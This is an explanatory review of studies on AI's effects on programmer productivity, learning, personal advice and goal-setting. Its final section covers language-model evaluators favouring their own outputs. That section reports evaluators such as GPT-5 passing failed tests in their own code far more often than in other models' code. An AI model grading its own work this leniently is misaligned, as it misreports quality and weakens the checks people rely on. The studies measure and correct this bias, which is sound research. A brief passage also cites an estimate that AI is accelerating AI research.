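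To explain the shrinking gains, Demirer and colleagues treat each stage of production as a combination of what arrives from the stage before, X, and further human work, H, such as reviewing and testing. A simple version with equal weights is

Y = (½Xᵖ + ½Hᵖ)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which makes p equal to −3 and means that code is a poor substitute for human attention. If X grows to 2.8 times its old level and H stays the same, Y rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise Y by only 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but any weights would put a ceiling on Y that only more human work, or automating that work, could raise.

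These tools weren't randomly assigned, so a developer might adopt an agent because she is about to start a big project that would have raised her output anyway. Demirer and colleagues found no sign that adopters' output was growing faster than other developers' before adoption, and they ran the same analysis on non-AI tools as a check. They still can't rule out that developers' plans changed just as they adopted the tools, and their data largely miss software that companies build for internal use.

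Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found something similar in 718 companies. After the companies introduced AI agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests (code changes submitted for colleagues to review) rose by 23%. The rate at which companies completed tasks and major features in their project-tracking systems did not change significantly, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. The study could have missed a small increase. The average time to review and merge a pull request rose from about 7 days to 10.5, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, and reviewers asked for corrections more often.

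### One company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records for 802 developers. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

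That is the figure a company would be tempted to announce. But anything else that changed over those months could have contributed to it, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use developers had reached by April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. However, productive developers may simply use AI more, so it is less certain that AI caused the later rise. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average effects after adoption of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues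 think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

People do not seem to have gamed the public target by, for example, splitting one change into several. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase in output.

Reviewers' workload doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while automated review spread to 84%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is reassuring in the short run. But if lighter review lets in faults that take a year to surface, these records would not show them. Spending on Claude Code also rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

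He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for the industry because the company was keen on AI and set no limits on its use. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but 12% and not statistically significant in older ones. This fits with METR's early finding of a slowdown on mature projects, so the two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest.

AI development may be an exception to the shrinking gains. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarizes METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. If that is right, faster work on individual tasks has led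 to faster improvement in the finished product. But the estimate depends on how well METR separated AI's contribution from other changes at Anthropic, and the company redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Outside programming

Demirer and colleagues cite a review that puts most of AI's productivity effects in coding, customer support, law, consulting and writing between 15% and 50%. According to a summary of this research by He and colleagues, less experienced people gained most in writing and customer support, and a field experiment led by Dell'Acqua found that performance fell on tasks beyond the model's abilities.

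Most of these studies used early chatbots, so they may understate what current assistants can do. They also mostly measured particular tasks, and how much a gain on one task improves the final result probably depends on the job. A reply to a customer is close to a finished product, whereas a lawyer's draft still has to go through a partner, a client and perhaps a court.

### What people say about their own productivity

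Surveys usually give higher figures than trials. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who reported using Claude in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive as a result. The same survey is the source of the earlier figure that 27% of Claude-assisted work would not otherwise have been done. If we treat the 59% and 27% as shares of output, about 16% of what they produced was this extra work. If all of it was worthless, the gain in useful work was about 26%, so by their own account the gain was between 26% and 50%.

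Anthropic reports that merged pull requests per engineer rose by 67% when its engineering teams adopted Claude Code, and says this roughly corroborates the survey. But this is a raw rise, like the 2.09 at the company He and colleagues studied, and may partly reflect other changes. The survey responses were not anonymous, so employees may have hesitated to say that their employer's main product doesn't help them much. Employees who were especially keen on Claude may also have been more likely to answer. Even so, some reported spending much more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up its code.

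Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) covers many more people but measures productivity less directly. Users answered open-ended questions, and Claude rated how much more productive each person seemed to be, from 1 to 7, so the scores are an AI evaluator's interpretation of self-reports. The average was 5.1, which Anthropic describes as "substantially more productive". For 42% of respondents, the answers gave no clear indication either way.

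The scale is also lopsided, with one level for less productive (1), one for no change (2) and five for gains. A score of 4 therefore means a moderate improvement, though a reader might take it for the neutral midpoint. Someone who said they had finished a four-hour job in half the time would get a 5, but we can't turn an average of 5.1 into a percentage. Among people who mentioned productivity effects, 48% described being able to do new kinds of work, while 40% emphasised speed. The first group may have no earlier completion time to compare with.

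METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. Few of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually enthusiastic. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could find public output from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

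Looking back, respondents also thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial was under way that month, and AI was slowing its developers down. This is a reason to be wary of the figures for 2026, although the two results don't directly contradict each other because they come from different people doing different work.

### Why the estimates shrink

The table gives the main results for technical work as multiples, where 1 means no change. The last column describes how well each figure would estimate the gain in useful work.

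| Method | What it counts | Result | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI evaluator reading METR staff's transcripts | Estimated time by hand ÷ time with AI | 2.1 to 11.6 | Too high |
| Survey of technical workers (METR) | Speed | 3 | Too high |
| Same survey | Value of work | 1.4 to 2 | Probably too high |
| Staff survey (Anthropic) | Productivity | 1.5 | Probably too high |
| Trial, early 2025 (Becker and colleagues) | Time on tasks listed in advance | 0.84 | Unclear, and too low for current tools |
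| Trial, late 2025 (METR) | Time on tasks listed in advance | 1.22 (returning developers), 1.04 (new ones) | Too low |
| Records of one firm (He and colleagues) | Pull requests per developer | 1.46 | Too high for most firms |
| Records of 718 firms (Chen and Stratton) | Pull requests | 1.23 | Too high if review holds work up |
| GitHub records (Demirer and colleagues) | Commits | 2.8 | Too high |
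| Same records | Releases | 1.3 | Unclear, because quality is unknown |

Some of this spread is error, and some arises because the studies measure different things, so figures that differ could all be accurate. For example, a programmer's own output rises by less than the speed-up on her coding tasks because she codes for only part of the day. Her team's finished output rises by even less if her colleagues review code no faster than before.

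People's reports can differ from measurements because the people are mistaken or because the two cover different quantities, and we can tell which only where a study keeps one of these fixed. In its first trial, METR asked developers about the same quantity it measured for them. They believed they had saved 20% of their time when they had spent 19% more, so the 39-percentage-point gap reflects a mistaken belief, apart from sampling error.

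The gap between commits and releases exists mostly because they are different measures of output. Demirer and colleagues used the same method for both, and neither figure relied on guesses. If adopters were about to become busier anyway, that would have inflated both figures. METR also asked the same people about speed and value in its survey, and their answers fell from 3 for speed to between 1.4 and 2 for value. Both answers may be too high, but much of the drop probably comes from asking about value instead of speed.

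For the company that He and colleagues studied, the raw figure of 2.09 and the estimate of 1.46 measure the same quantity but use different comparisons. The estimate removes about half of the raw increase on a logarithmic scale. Some of the removed half would have happened without AI. The rest could be an effect of AI that spread to everyone, for instance through faster automated review, and the method would wrongly exclude it.

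Nobody can yet make this separation for transcript estimates. None of these studies ran an AI evaluator on the transcripts of people who were also in a trial. METR knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had paired even a survey with a field experiment measuring the same quantity in the same people.

A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could give the evaluator transcripts from the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI and have it estimate how long each would have taken by hand. Because the assignment was random, the average estimate should match the average time developers logged on the tasks without AI, if the evaluator is accurate. If it estimated five hours on average and the developers took two, its estimates for that kind of work would be two and a half times too long. The test would cover only tasks that developers were willing to risk doing by hand, so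 it would reveal least about the large jobs that people now give to agents, where transcript estimates of time saved are highest.

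## Learning, advice and lasting personal change

A trial that measures how much time an assistant saves can stop when the task ends. But when someone uses an assistant to learn statistics, make up with their brother or take up running, most of the benefit comes weeks or months after the transcript ends, when the assistant isn't there.

When a student asks for the solution to a practice problem, a complete and correct reply does the work that would have taught her something. Most rubrics reward completeness and correctness, so the reply could score well for the same qualities that kept her from learning. Delegation isn't always a mistake, since someone who needs one spreadsheet formula a year has little reason to learn how to write it. But for a user who wants the skill, the benefit is the difference the reply makes to what she can later do unaided.

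In records of AI use, it is far easier to see people applying skills they already have than acquiring new ones. Experiments can measure skill acquisition, but not on the scale at which people use AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the *stock-formation gap*.

### Better practice, no better exams

In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. The students practised maths in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some had a plain chatbot running on GPT-4, some had a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and the rest had no AI. Everyone then took an exam without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do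 Worse on Tests* gives the results relative to the group without AI:

| Group | Practice problems solved | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | No difference |

We can only infer how an AI evaluator would have scored these conversations. If it scored whether the assistant had resolved the request, it would probably have rated the plain chatbot highly whenever the answer was right. If it scored teaching quality, it might have preferred the chatbot that gave hints, and so ranked the two chatbots correctly. But it would probably still have judged that students learned more with the hints than they would have alone, because they solved more than twice as many problems. Only the later exam, which students who had never had AI also took, showed that they had not learned more.

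Students who had used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, so asking them would not have given an accurate measure. People's poor sense of their own learning is also a reason not to treat the fall in self-rated capability among young Claude users as a measured loss of skill.

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports a milder version of the same result in a university course on mathematical proof. Researchers randomly gave 75 students early access to AI support, while another 78 had to wait. Early access raised homework scores by 2.56 points (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 4.94). On the midterm, which students took without AI, the early group averaged 69.95 and the later group 71.52, a difference that could easily be chance. An evaluator with only the conversations and homework would probably have reported a benefit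 that the exam did not detect.

### Programmers learning a new library

Adults learning at work may face the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, had an assistant running on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions on request. Everyone could search the web and had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs. Afterwards, they took a quiz on Trio without AI.

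InfoQ (2026) reports that the programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, which is large, but with so few people the true figure could be much smaller. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference was not statistically significant.

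An evaluator would probably have rated these conversations highly. Everyone with AI finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time, and some users thanked the assistant when the code worked. This is again an inference, but conversations full of working code would seem to give an evaluator little warning of the quiz results.

Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The median participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it, and the widest gap in quiz scores was on debugging questions. If we measure speed, we count errors as a drawback, but here they may have helped people learn.

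The experiment gave participants little reason to learn, however. They were told to finish as fast as they could, received a flat $150, and would not need Trio afterwards. A new employee who had to maintain the code might use the assistant differently. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it doesn't show whether the gap lasted.

### Trials in which AI improved unaided results

Other trials have found that people learn more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They allowed a randomly chosen subset to use AI, including ChatGPT with no special teaching instructions, and then tested everyone without AI.

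Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on the immediate test and 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) higher a week later. The essays they wrote without AI that week were also better, by 0.24 standard deviations. About 30% of the students with access never used AI. If access helped only those who used it, the average gain among users was about 10 points on the immediate test and 5.6 a week later.

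An AI evaluator would probably have scored these conversations well, and they did help students on average. But it would have had more trouble telling which students they helped. Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of AI users as working with the assistant, mostly by asking for explanations, and 9% as having it do the work for them. The second group handed in better essays than students without AI, but had no such advantage when they wrote unaided a week later. That group was only about seven people if about half of the students had access to AI.

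AI systems designed for teaching have also done well:

- *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports trials of Medly, a tutoring platform, with students preparing for GCSE science, an exam that pupils in England usually take at 16. Students with Medly averaged 13.95 marks on the final test, compared with 11.39 for those who revised as usual, a gain of about 0.33 standard deviations. Almost a third of the students never took that test, and more of them dropped out of the control group, which could have biased the result in either direction.
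- *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. Students gained as much from the AI tutors as from the human ones. Both kinds of tutor knew which questions a student had got wrong on a first test, but not what would be on the second.
- In an undergraduate physics trial that *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) summarises, students learned more in the short term from a purpose-built AI tutor than from classes that already used active learning, a demanding comparison.

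An evaluator would probably have approved of these lessons too, but it might have approved just as much of the hints in Turkey, even though students given those hints did no better on the exam than students who had practised alone. Patient explanations and well-chosen hints look similar in a transcript whether or not the student would have learned as much without them.

Experience may matter as well. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. However, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes three experiments, led by Liu, in which AI help improved people's performance in maths and reading but left them less persistent and less successful once they no longer had it.

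### What the learner stops doing

Contractor and Reyes offer a model that could explain much of the disagreement. A student divides her effort between research and writing. She learns from both, and writing also produces the essay. In a simplified version,

knowledge gained = a × research effort + b × writing effort

An assistant that explains things well raises a, while one that writes the essay changes neither a nor b but takes away her reason to make the effort.

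Suppose a is 2, b is 1, and she would normally put in 10 units of research and 20 of writing, for a gain of 40. If the assistant's explanations raise a to 3 and she works as before, she gains 50. If the assistant writes the essay and she does only the research, she gains 20. In both cases the essay might be better than the one she would have written without help, so its quality wouldn't show which had happened.

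Students in this experiment were told to learn the topic, and their pay depended on how well they did. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were told to hurry. In Turkey, students were meant to learn by solving the problems, so a student who copied a solution skipped most of the lesson. These differences fit the results, but the trials also differed in subject, age group and software, so we can't isolate the cause by comparing them.

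### Signs of learning in a conversation

If learning depends on how people use an assistant, the transcript might contain some of the evidence. An evaluator could look at who does the reasoning, whether the user asks for explanations, and whether she keeps asking for the same kind of help.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers who had AI and sorted most of them into six patterns:

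| How they used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
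| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The top group and the people who delegated everything both had the assistant write their code, so an evaluator that judged only the code request would find little difference between them. The lowest scorers were among the most active users, with 5 to 15 requests each, so a measure of engagement would have rated them highly. People who pasted the assistant's code scored about the same as those who typed it out by hand.

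The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Someone who already understands programming well may ask better questions and also do better on a quiz.

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), Li, Bianchi and colleagues tested similar signs with 250 people playing Connect Four or Othello. Each person solved a puzzle with an assistant, then one or two related puzzles without it. The researchers told the assistant the best next move, so that wrong answers would not cause differences between conversations.

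| Behaviour in the conversation | Correlation with later unaided play |
|---|---|
| User thinks aloud | +0.36 |
| User asks for the solution | −0.22 |
| Assistant explains the position | +0.23 |
| Assistant gives the next move | −0.24 |

So the transcripts contained some information about later performance, but a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation. That might be useful for comparing large groups, but it is weak evidence of whether a particular person learned. It also doesn't show that thinking aloud causes learning, because a player who already half understands the position has more to say about it. Li and colleagues excluded people who seemed skilled and recorded everyone's first move before the assistant was available, but one move is a rough measure of ability.

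Counting such behaviours over a whole session may miss important changes during it. *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning* (2026) used data from 95 students who took a test before and after working with an AI. The students' overall mix of behaviours and time spent chatting did not detectably improve predictions based on the first test. Including changes in how they sought help during the session raised the share of variation explained in second-test scores from 15.5% to 25.9%. An evaluator that labels messages one at a time and averages the labels would miss these changes.

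Some of the best signs that a user has benefited may be missing from the transcript. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), students who tried a problem before asking the AI, checked its answers or corrected its mistakes tended to do better on the exam. The researchers identified these students by recording whether each one had attempted the problem before the chat and how they had changed the answer afterwards, information that a company would usually lack.

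Repeated requests are also ambiguous. If a man asks for the same kind of spreadsheet formula every week, he evidently hasn't learned to write it, but he may never have wanted to. An evaluator could flag the pattern, but someone would have to ask him or test him to find out what it meant. Benchmarks that score how well an assistant's replies support learning also don't measure whether users learned, unless someone tests the learners too.

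### Advice that people follow

Advice about health, work or relationships benefits users only if they act on it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, studied both whether people act on such advice and whether they benefit. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), it recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. About 95% of participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

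By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the assistant's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received suggestions from it. People were no less likely to follow advice when the stakes were higher.

The institute used several AI evaluators on the conversations. One, trained on professionals' judgements of good and harmful advice, flagged suspect messages so the system could replace them before anyone saw them. The researchers reviewed the flagged messages by hand and judged 0.09% of everything the assistant wrote to be potentially harmful. They did not publish a general helpfulness score, but an evaluator would probably have given the advice a high one, because it was mostly safe, it addressed a real problem, and people followed it.

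The later survey found no corresponding gain in wellbeing. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group on a combined wellbeing measure, perhaps because they had spent 20 minutes thinking about something unpleasant. Two to three weeks later, the difference was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04.

Without a control group, a company could easily have concluded that the advice worked, because people who followed it improved by 0.11 more than people who didn't. But in the hobby group, the gap between those who followed suggestions and those who didn't was even larger, at 0.17. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated, or more inclined to say that things are going well.

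Giving the assistant personal details about the user raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Their later wellbeing was 0.05 higher than that of people who received less personal advice, but still no higher than in the hobby group.

The advice may still have helped. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so if both kinds of conversation helped, comparing them would hide the benefit. A general wellbeing score may also miss the benefit of solving a specific problem. Someone who books a medical appointment or asks for a pay rise might benefit a great deal without feeling different three weeks later. The study tested one short conversation with a model that is now old, and it relied on participants' own reports of whether they had followed the advice.

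The timing of the measurement also matters. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people were happier just after brief chatbot conversations on emotional topics than after writing about the same topics alone. The two findings are compatible because a real improvement in mood can fade within a month.

### Goals that people didn't write

We have to guess how an evaluator would have scored the assistant's help in the advice trial, but we know this for an experiment on personal goals. *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) asked 470 American adults to write at least 100 words about their past year. Around half, chosen at random, then read a short definition of SMART goals (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound) and wrote three goals of their own. The others received three goals that GPT-5.2 had drafted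 from their reflections, and had to retype them word for word.

Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored every goal from 1 to 5 on the SMART criteria. The table gives the averages, with differences measured in standard deviations. Participants gave their own ratings from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Own goals | AI-written goals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, according to the AI evaluator | 3.70 | 4.69 | 2.26 higher for AI |
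| Quality, according to human raters (90 goals) | 3.06 | 4.29 | 2.60 higher for AI |
| Feeling that the goals are one's own | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 lower for AI |
| Commitment | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 lower for AI |
| Personal importance | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 lower for AI |

Two weeks later, 332 people returned. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8% said they had acted on at least two of the three, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals. Those who had written their own goals also remembered them more accurately.

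The evaluator passed the usual check of agreement with human raters. Its scores correlated 0.86 with theirs, and the raters preferred the AI-written goals by an even wider margin. An evaluator reading a whole conversation in which an assistant drafted such goals would probably have given them similarly high scores. Both the evaluator and the raters scored how well a goal was worded, but its value to the person depends on whether they act on it.

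Chi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to *psychological ownership*, the feeling that a goal is one's own. In their analysis, ownership accounted for about a third of the effect on whether people acted. It fell most among people with little general confidence in their abilities, who may be especially likely to ask an assistant for help.

The gap in action may be smaller than it looks. People reported their own actions, and one concrete step toward a goal counted as acting on it. People who wrote their own goals might have chosen things they were about to do anyway. A precise AI-written goal, such as running three times a week, could also have made people stricter about what counted as a step. Participants also couldn't reject or edit the AI's goals, which they could do in an ordinary conversation.

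The result also depends on what people would have done without AI. The comparison group reflected on their year and wrote three careful goals, which many people would never do unprompted. The study had no group without goals, so it can't show whether AI-written goals are better than none. In a separate trial cited by Chi and colleagues, people with an AI coach for career goals had made more progress after two weeks than people with no support, but no more than people who had answered a written questionnaire.

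## Models grading themselves and related models

In the experiment on personal goals, the AI evaluator came from Google and the model that drafted the goals came from OpenAI. Companies that measure their own assistants often use the same model to produce the output and evaluate it. For example, Claude judged how often Claude's conversations succeeded and estimated how much time Claude saved. The worry is *self-preference*, an evaluator's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. But a model whose answers are better should score them higher, so researchers have to separate bias from correct judgement.

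### Why a win rate is not enough

Suppose two models each compare 100 of their own answers with another model's, and each picks its own answer 70 times. The first model's answers are better on 70 questions, and it picks exactly those. The second model's answers are better on only 50 questions, and it picks those plus 20 answers that are worse than the other model's. Both models grade themselves as winning 70% of the time, which is accurate for the first but 20 percentage points too high for the second.

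Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the bias into two parts. In slightly simplified notation,

bias = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − r)

where a is the share of comparisons in which the model's own answer is better, r is how often it picks its own answer when that answer is better, and u is how often it picks its own answer when that answer is worse. The first model has a bias of zero. The second has a = 0.5, r = 1 and u = 0.4, which gives a bias of 20 percentage points.

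The two parts can cancel. If the second model also rejected 40% of its better answers, its overall bias would be zero, even though it would still choose 40% of its worse ones. Researchers who study self-preference therefore look mainly at u. To measure u, they need to know which answer is better without asking the model, either from a program that checks the answers or from someone else's labels.

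*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI scores for feedback on programming students' work. OpenAI's o1 and nine teaching assistants wrote feedback on 90 student answers. Three of the researchers then scored all 360 pieces of feedback out of ten without knowing who had written each one, and o1 scored them too. By the human scores, o1 averaged 8.5 and the teaching assistants about 7.9, and only two of the nine teaching assistants did better than o1. A higher average score for its own feedback would therefore have been accurate, but o1 exaggerated the difference by scoring its own feedback higher than the human raters did and the teaching assistants' feedback lower.

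We can write the exaggeration as

excess = (o1's score − human score, for o1's feedback) − (o1's score − human score, for the assistants' feedback)

Subtracting the second bracket removes any general leniency or strictness. The result still doesn't show that o1 favours itself in particular, because the only other authors were people. o1 might have favoured AI writing in general, or longer feedback, since its own averaged 61 words while seven of the nine human assistants averaged under 40. o1 is also an old model now, and it agreed with the human raters less than they agreed with each other.

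### How much bias remains after a control

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) drew attention to models' preference for their own output. When models compared news summaries, those that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. Later researchers added questions with checkable answers and outside labels, so that they could count only the cases in which a model wrongly preferred its own answer.

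Roytburg and colleagues argue that even these cases don't show self-preference. A model that gets a question wrong often doesn't understand it well enough to judge other answers either. If it guesses, it will pick its own wrong answer about half the time, even if it doesn't favour itself.

Their control works as follows. They take a question on which the evaluator's answer lost to a rival's, and find a third model's answer that lost to the same rival. They then ask the evaluator to choose between the third model's answer and the rival's, and calculate

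excess = P(picks its own losing answer) − P(picks the third model's losing answer)

The second model in the earlier example picked its own losing answers 40% of the time. If it also picked a third model's losing answers 36% of the time, only four percentage points of the 40% would be self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to 37,448 comparisons while re-running four earlier studies. Only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. The average hides a lot of variation, as these examples show:

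| Evaluator | Task | How often it picked its own losing answer | Excess over the control (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | News summaries | 46.8% | −22.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple-choice exam questions | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple-choice exam questions | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Maths problems | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | General requests | 43.5% | 22.9 |

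The first two rows come from the re-run of the 2024 experiment. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 picked other models' losing summaries more often than their own, so the original finding may have had little to do with self-preference. But GPT-4 had only 59 losing summaries, and another model, GPT-5, determined which summaries had lost. Several of the larger models still preferred their own answers by about 20 percentage points.

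The control is imperfect because a third model's answer may lose to the rival by more or less than the evaluator's own answer did, and a wrong answer from a strong model can be more convincing than one from a weak model. Roytburg and colleagues found that evaluators and the models that supplied the substitute answers had similar overall win rates, which makes this less of a concern. But where the substitute came from the evaluator's own model family, the control would also subtract any bias the evaluator has towards other models in that family. All the models tested are much less capable than current ones.

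### Marking against a list of criteria

Companies increasingly have evaluators check one answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria, instead of asking which of two answers is better. This seems to leave less room for bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested it with 12 models that marked their own and one another's work. Their measure starts with

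O(J, G) = the share of criteria failed by model G that evaluator J marks as met

and their harmful self-preference ratio is

ratio = O(J, J) ÷ the average of O(J, G) over models from other families

A ratio of 1 means the evaluator misses its own failures as often as it misses those of unrelated models. A ratio of 2 means it misses its own twice as often.

For programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the evaluator read code and judged whether it would pass each of a set of tests. Running the tests showed whether those judgments were correct. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the criteria included accuracy, communication and whether the assistant referred someone to emergency care. The table gives results for seven of the 12 evaluators.

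| Evaluator | Own failed code tests it passed | Unrelated models' failed tests it passed | Ratio, code | Ratio, health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 1.54 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.2 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 | 1.10 |
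| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | 1.12 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is high largely because GPT-5 rarely missed other models' failures. Llama 4 Maverick overlooked twice as large a share of its own failures as GPT-5 did, but its ratio is only 1.3. GPT-5's code also rarely failed, so overlooking its own failures would have raised its score by only about two percentage points. Its oversights raised unrelated models' scores by less than half a point on average.

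Some of the ratio arises because strong programmers make subtler mistakes, which any evaluator would find harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on only the tests that both had failed, the ratio fell to 5.5 (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 12.8), much lower than 20 but still well above 1. One plausible explanation for the remaining gap is that GPT-5 misread some problems when writing the code and misread them the same way when marking it. That would bias its scores even if it had no preference for its own style.

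No program can check the health criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five models from different families as the reference. Against that reference, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points more out of 100 than its scoring of other models would predict. The excess was 10.9 points for Gemma 3 4B and 1.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Gemma 3 12B gave itself 2.1 points fewer than predicted. The panel also ranked GPT-5 first, with 71 points to the runner-up's 63, so GPT-5's extra points would only have widened its existing lead. A difference of that size could decide which of two closely matched models ranks higher.

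These health results are less certain than the code results, because GPT-5 may sometimes have been right when the panel was wrong. The panel also included gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model. When the researchers rebuilt the panel without models related to the evaluator, the ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 for GPT-5 and from 1.00 to 1.26 for gpt-oss-120b. Including related models in the panel can therefore hide some of an evaluator's bias.

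Self-preference was stronger on criteria from conversations about communication and emergency referrals. The estimate for communication is very imprecise, as the extra increase in the odds of overrating could be anywhere from about 1.1-fold to 38-fold. Still, people disagree most about judgements like these, and evaluating an ordinary helpful conversation requires many of them.

### Length, familiarity and self-recognition

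Pombal and colleagues looked for possible causes of the bias. Length seems to matter, especially for code, where the ratio was 0.9 for the shortest quarter of each evaluator's programs and 5.3 for the longest quarter. Long programs are harder to check, so the difficulty problem may explain part of this increase. For health answers, the ratio rose only from 0.96 to 1.10.

Another theory is that language models give high scores to familiar text, including their own. Researchers measure familiarity by *perplexity*, which is low when a model can easily predict a text. If familiarity explained all the bias, an evaluator would not favor its own outputs over other models' equally familiar ones. Among the most familiar quarter of programs, however, the ratio was still 1.48. It was 1.03 for health answers, but the nine evaluators in this test had shown little bias on those to begin with.

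The clearest difference appeared when the researchers asked the same nine evaluators whether they had written each output. The ratio was 1.88 for code that an evaluator claimed as its own and 0.72 for its own code that it failed to recognise. This fits the 2024 finding, but it doesn't show that recognition causes the leniency. An evaluator might claim a program because it looks correct, and pass it for the same reason. To test this, researchers would need to change whether an evaluator attributes the code to itself, without changing the code.

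### Relatives and shared training

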